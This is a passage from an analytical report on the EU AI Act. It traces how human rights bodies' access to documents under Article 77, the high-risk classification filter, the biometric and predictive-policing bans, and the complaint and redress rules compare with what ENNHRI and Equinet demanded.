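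By then the Commission had proposed changing Article 77 so that requests would go to the market surveillance authority. It presented this as a clarification that would strengthen cooperation, and the same reason appears in the preamble to the adopted law. A single contact point in each country would also reduce repetition, since a provider selling across Europe could receive requests for the same file from many of the 210 authorities. IHREC itself warned of duplicate requests from Ireland's nine bodies. It proposed a national gateway that would share notifications and organise cooperation but would not decide who could see a company's documents.

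ENNHRI, Equinet and IHREC thought the Commission's change would cause delay and let regulators filter the information. They also thought it would threaten the independence of rights bodies, which would need another authority's help to gather evidence. The networks' joint statement of March 2026 cited the Paris Principles' requirements on access to documents.

The concern about independence is most serious when an NHRI investigates the government. The Act requires market surveillance authorities to act independently and impartially, but they do not have to meet the Paris Principles, and an authority may rely on funding from the government whose software the NHRI is examining. The objection about delay is harder to judge in advance, because a well-staffed regulator might obtain a file faster than a small NHRI could, while an overworked one might leave the request unanswered for months.

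### Article 77 since July 2026

The European Parliament and Council kept the Commission's basic idea and widened the range of documents that rights bodies can request. IHREC had welcomed this change when the Commission proposed it.

| | 2024 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Documentation about Annex III systems | Any information or documentation under the Act |
| Where the request goes | Not specified, but the body must inform the market surveillance authority | To the market surveillance authority |
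| Getting documents from companies | No procedure | Market surveillance authority requests them from the provider or deployer where necessary |
| Speed | No rule | Without undue delay |
| Format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language and machine-readable format, by electronic means |
| Cooperation | Duties on market surveillance authorities, in other articles | Mutual duty to cooperate and assist, in Article 77 itself |

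The scope therefore extends beyond Annex III. An NHRI can now seek documents about AI in a medical device, for example, or a provider's written reasons for treating a listed system as not high-risk. It must still show that it needs them for its mandate. The rules on testing did not change and refer only to high-risk systems, so an NHRI may be able to get documents about some systems that it cannot ask the regulator to test.

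The preamble to the amending law also states that rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to request information directly from companies. The AI Act leaves those powers untouched, as the EDPS (2026) told members of the European Parliament in March. But this helps data protection authorities, which have powers under the GDPR, far more than it helps the many NHRIs whose national law may not let them demand files from a private software company. Direct access under the AI Act would have given these NHRIs a new power.

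The bodies covered by Article 77 never got to use the access power as worded in 2024, because an amendment replaced that wording six days before the article started to apply. The new power is also of little use until the postponed high-risk rules start, because providers do not yet have to draw up technical documentation for Annex III systems.

It is also unclear how an NHRI should proceed when the AI Office supervises the system. Article 77 directs requests to the market surveillance authority, which the Act defines as a national authority. The AI Office has many of the same powers, but an NHRI might still have to ask the national authority to get the file from the Office.

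### An example: software that scores welfare claimants for fraud

Suppose a government has designated its NHRI under Article 77 and the high-risk rules already apply. The NHRI hears that a city's welfare agency uses software to give claimants a fraud score, and that single mothers seem to get high scores unusually often. The agency relies on the scores when deciding whose benefits to stop or reclaim, so the software is on the Annex III list.

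Under the 2024 wording, the NHRI could ask the agency for its fundamental rights impact assessment and the software company for its technical documentation, and it would tell the market surveillance authority that it had done so. The company might cooperate, or it might argue that Article 77 does not apply because its software is not high-risk. The company would also risk little by giving an incomplete answer, because the Act's fines for misleading information apply to answers given to regulators, not to NHRIs. Unless national law gave the NHRI stronger powers, it might still have to ask the regulator for help.

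Under the 2026 wording, the NHRI first asks the regulator for documents. The regulator should already have the results of the agency's impact assessment, and it must obtain any other necessary documents from the agency or the company. The company can no longer block the request just by denying that the software is high-risk, and it risks a fine if it sends the regulator misleading information. But the NHRI has to convince the regulator that it needs each document, and a regulator that interprets "necessary" narrowly could withhold part of the file. If national law lets the NHRI demand documents from public bodies, it can still approach the agency directly.

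If the documents give an overall error rate but no separate figure for single parents, the NHRI can, under either wording, make a reasoned request for the market surveillance authority to test the software. The authority might feed it pairs of invented claimants who differ only in whether they are single parents, and compare the scores. If single parents consistently score higher, the NHRI can publish its findings and urge the agency to stop using the software. In some countries it could also support a claimant in court. But only the market surveillance authority can use the Act to order the agency or the company to fix the problem.

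## What became of ENNHRI's demands on risk classification, bans and remedies?

Deployers have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment only for high-risk systems, and an NHRI cannot ask for an assessment that was not required. ENNHRI therefore cared a great deal about who decides which systems are high-risk.

### Who decides what is high-risk?

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, every use listed in Annex III was high-risk. The Council and Parliament each added a filter that would let providers take their own systems out of that category. In November 2023 Equinet and ENNHRI asked negotiators to drop the filter. They argued that developers lack the expertise to judge risks to equality and fundamental rights, and would be tempted to play those risks down to avoid scrutiny. They also cited a negative opinion from Parliament's Legal Service. Many campaign groups also wanted the filter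 dropped. AlgorithmWatch's *Statement with 118 organizations* called it a dangerous loophole, and Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* warned that larger companies would under-classify their systems.

There is a reasonable case for some kind of filter. Annex III lists areas of use, such as hiring, and software can play a trivial part in any of them. Without one, a program that only finds duplicate job applications would have needed risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, at some cost and with little benefit to applicants.

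Lawmakers kept the filter. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the adopted wording, under which a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions, for which the Act's preamble gives examples:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding those duplicates.
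- It improves work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the language of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. It might flag that a teacher's grades have departed from their usual pattern.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

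A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling, a term from the GDPR, means using personal data to automatically evaluate traits such as someone's work performance, reliability or behaviour. Software that ranks job applicants by their CVs or gives welfare claimants a fraud score does this, so its providers cannot use the exemption.

This rule resolves much of ENNHRI's objection, because the systems most likely to discriminate usually evaluate individuals. But the provider first judges whether its software does so. Suppose a company sells software that summarises asylum interviews for the official who decides the case. The company might call this preparatory work, although a summary that leaves out an account of torture could change the decision. A market surveillance authority can overrule the company only if it examines the system.

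The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines with examples of high-risk and non-high-risk systems. It published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment in May.

### The register of exempted systems

A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasons and show them to national authorities on request. It must also register the system in the EU database under Article 49(2). To save companies money, the Commission proposed deleting the registration duty in November 2025.

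This was ENNHRI and Equinet's first objection to the 2026 amendments. In the joint statement that the College voor de Rechten van de Mens sent to the Dutch senate, they argued that without registration, affected people and rights bodies would find it almost impossible to check whether providers were using the exemption lawfully. They noted that the EU already has stricter registration rules for medical devices and electrical equipment. They also doubted that companies would save much, since registration involves little paperwork.

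Parliament and Council both refused to delete the registration duty, a position that Amnesty International's *Open Letter* welcomed. In the amending law, they describe registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but they also shorten the entry. Providers must still identify themselves and the system, describe its purpose and name the condition they rely on. They no longer have to summarise why the system meets that condition or list the countries where it is available.

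ENNHRI won the main point, but the two deleted items would have been useful to its members. Without them, an NHRI in Portugal can find out that a system exists and that its provider calls it preparatory, but not whether anyone in Portugal can buy it. To learn the provider's reasons, the NHRI has to go through the market surveillance authority.

### Biometric surveillance

Biometric systems work from physical or behavioural features such as a face or a way of walking. In 2023 Equinet and ENNHRI objected to exceptions that negotiators were discussing for using these systems to identify people live in public places, infer their emotions or sort them into groups. They argued that no compelling evidence showed these uses helped public order or national security, and that the exceptions therefore failed the EU Charter's tests of necessity and proportionality.

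The networks mostly cited evidence of harm, and some of it came from settings other than policing. The Dutch example concerned software for detecting cheating in exams. If such software recognises some faces less reliably than others, police should worry about it too, but that is not evidence of how often live facial recognition finds missing children.

Parliament had voted to ban live identification in public places without exceptions. The text that the Council of the EU adopted in May 2024 bans it only for law enforcement, and allows police to use it for three purposes:

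- to look for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- to find someone suspected of one of the serious crimes listed in the Act, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing them. They must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, register the system and get permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without permission if they request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete all data and results. The ban does not cover a supermarket that scans shoppers' faces for people it has barred. The GDPR and the high-risk rules apply instead.

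Searching recorded footage is legal. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows that "real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but the ban does not cover a search the next day. When police search recorded footage for a particular suspect, Article 26 requires them to get permission beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need permission to first identify a possible suspect from facts linked to the crime. The permission requirement is also among the postponed high-risk rules.

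The ban on AI systems that infer emotions covers only workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. Police and border guards may still use these systems, which are classed as high-risk. That is hard to justify if the ban exists to protect people who cannot easily refuse, because a suspect or an asylum seeker has even less choice than an employee.

The ban on sorting people by biometric data covers attempts to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, union membership, or political, religious or philosophical beliefs. It does not mention disability, age or gender, all of which matter to equality bodies. It also exempts the sorting of biometric data in law enforcement.

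Lawmakers reopened Article 5 in 2026 but left these bans unchanged. They added two more, one on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026. The older bans have applied since February 2025, and regulators have had powers to enforce them since August 2025. About a year after the older bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any enforcement action.

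### Predictive policing

Predictive policing means using data to forecast who will break the law, or where. In late 2023, negotiators were considering adding it to the ban on social scoring. That ban concerns systems that rate people by their behaviour or personality, leading to unfair treatment. Equinet and ENNHRI wanted a separate ban on predictive policing that covered both crimes and administrative offences (breaches that an authority punishes without a criminal trial).

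The networks feared that the combined version of the ban would apply only where police acted on a fully automated prediction, so a force could avoid it by having an officer approve each result. They thought the officer's approval would protect nobody, because people tend to trust a computer's output and the predictions reflect past bias. If police have stopped young men from one neighbourhood more often than others, police records will make those men look more dangerous, and officers will stop them again.

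Negotiators did create a separate but narrow ban in Article 5(1)(d). It prohibits assessing or predicting the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime remain legal if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

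| System | ENNHRI's demand | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts from age, address and debts that a named man will commit burglary | Banned | Banned |
| Predicts whether a convicted burglar will reoffend, using a profile and verified facts about his case | Banned | Probably allowed |
| Predicts which streets will have the most burglaries | Probably banned | Allowed |
| Predicts which welfare claimants will break reporting rules, where this is an administrative offence | Banned | Allowed |

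The adopted wording addresses the networks' concern about officers who approve everything. "Solely" describes the basis for the prediction, not whether a human checks it, so an officer's signature would not make a system legal if its predictions rested solely on the prohibited grounds.

But a police force may be able to avoid the ban by adding facts to the profile, as in the second case. The Act treats systems that combine a profile with such facts as high-risk. Software that only maps burglaries is not clearly on the high-risk list, although it can have the effect the networks described. More patrols on a street lead to more recorded offences there, and the software then recommends still more patrols.

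Tax and customs authorities cannot check everyone, and many use risk scores to choose whom to inspect. ENNHRI's proposed ban on predicting administrative offences could have pushed them towards random checks or officials' hunches, which can also be biased. The networks' papers do not discuss this drawback.

### Complaints and explanations

People often do not know that an AI system has affected them. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not be told that software was involved. Equinet and ENNHRI therefore wanted NHRIs and equality bodies to be able to complain to regulators in their own name, even without an identifiable victim. They pointed to a similar option in the GDPR, which lets countries allow non-profit groups to complain without a victim's instructions.

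Article 85 gives the networks most of what they wanted on complaints. Any natural or legal person with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants do not need to show a specific interest. An NHRI that is a legal person under national law can therefore complain about CV-sorting software without first finding a rejected applicant. The wording follows the Council's draft, which the networks had praised in April 2023. Parliament's version gave the right to complain to people who thought that a system relating to them broke the rules.

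The handling of complaints is less satisfactory. As RGPD's *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* shows, the authority must take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 does not require it to investigate or to tell the complainant the result. Under the GDPR, someone who hears nothing from a data protection authority for three months can go to court. Parliament proposed a right to challenge AI regulators in court too, but negotiators dropped it.

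The complaint must also concern a breach of the AI Act. If a retailer's software discriminates even though the provider and the retailer have followed the Act, the applicant has to rely on discrimination law. The justification in the Act's preamble is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. Those remedies are effective for people who know what happened to them and can prove it, but the networks said both were difficult.

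Article 86 may help with proof. It lets people ask a deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk Annex III system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The networks did not ask for this right in their November papers; it came from Parliament. An NHRI cannot use it on its own behalf, and nobody can use it if the provider has validly exempted the system under Article 6(3).

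The networks also wanted a right to complain to the AI Office. The Office can now act on complaints about the AI systems it supervises, but the Act gives a formal right to complain about general-purpose models only to companies that build AI systems on them.

### Collective redress

One person rarely has the money or evidence to sue over a biased algorithm, so it matters whether an organisation can sue on behalf of a group. Parliament's draft allowed this through the EU directive on representative actions, which lets approved bodies take traders to court for consumers. The networks objected that a consumer law was too narrow for breaches of fundamental rights.

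Lawmakers kept the consumer route, which has been available since 27 July 2026. In the earlier examples, the bank customer with an unfair credit score can benefit as a consumer. The retailer's job applicant and the welfare claimant are not consumers, so they depend on whatever group actions their national law or other EU laws allow. ENNHRI's criticism therefore still applies to most uses listed in Annex III.

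### General-purpose models

In late 2023 negotiators planned to regulate the most capable foundation models more strictly than the rest. The networks welcomed enforcement at EU level but wanted independent testing and risk-reduction measures for every foundation model, with input from rights bodies, affected people and civil society. This would have placed the same burden on a small developer's model as on one with hundreds of millions of users.

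The Act kept the two levels. All providers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, though open-source models are exempt from some of them. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models and reduce the risks, including harm to fundamental rights. They can do the testing themselves. The AI Office may bring in independent experts for its own evaluations, but no outside body has to approve a model before its release.

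### Police, migration and national security

Exceptions for public authorities weaken several of these safeguards. Computer Weekly reported that the Council wanted more secrecy about police use of AI during the negotiations. The non-public section of the EU database shows that it largely succeeded.

AI that is part of the EU's large migration and security databases, such as the Visa Information System, has until the end of 2030 to comply if it was in use before August 2027. The Commission had wanted to exempt older systems unless a change in the databases' own legislation significantly altered them, so the final text is an improvement, but it will take effect slowly. Most people in these databases are foreigners, who may find it especially hard to challenge a decision from abroad.

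The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by a private contractor. If police also use the system for ordinary investigations, the Act applies.

### The argument over the delay

ENNHRI and Equinet objected in March 2026 that a delay would leave people exposed to discrimination, system failures and cyberattacks for years, and would penalise companies that had prepared on time. Lawmakers had given the late appointment of national authorities as one reason for the delay. The networks accepted that this might hold up enforcement, but said it did not justify postponing the duties.

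The Act's history supports that distinction. The bans applied six months before regulators could enforce them, and according to the preamble, the early start could still affect other proceedings, such as civil cases. For high-risk systems, lawmakers postponed both the duties and the fines, but they could have kept August 2026 for the duties and delayed only the fines. Companies would still have faced legal risk without finished standards, but a rejected applicant could have cited a duty already in force.

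| ENNHRI's demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Treat every Annex III use as high-risk | Providers can exempt low-risk systems, but never those that profile people |
| Keep the register of exempted systems | Kept in 2026, with less detail |
| Ban live biometric identification in public without exceptions | Banned for police, with three exceptions |
| Ban emotion recognition without exceptions | Banned only at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
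| Ban biometric categorisation without exceptions | Banned for some traits, with an exception for law enforcement |
| Ban predictive policing separately, including for administrative offences | Separate ban, limited to predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality |
| Let NHRIs complain without a victim | Open to any legal person, with no right to a decision |
| Extend collective redress beyond consumers | Consumers only |
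| Test all general-purpose models independently | Providers evaluate models with systemic risk |
| Start the high-risk rules in August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
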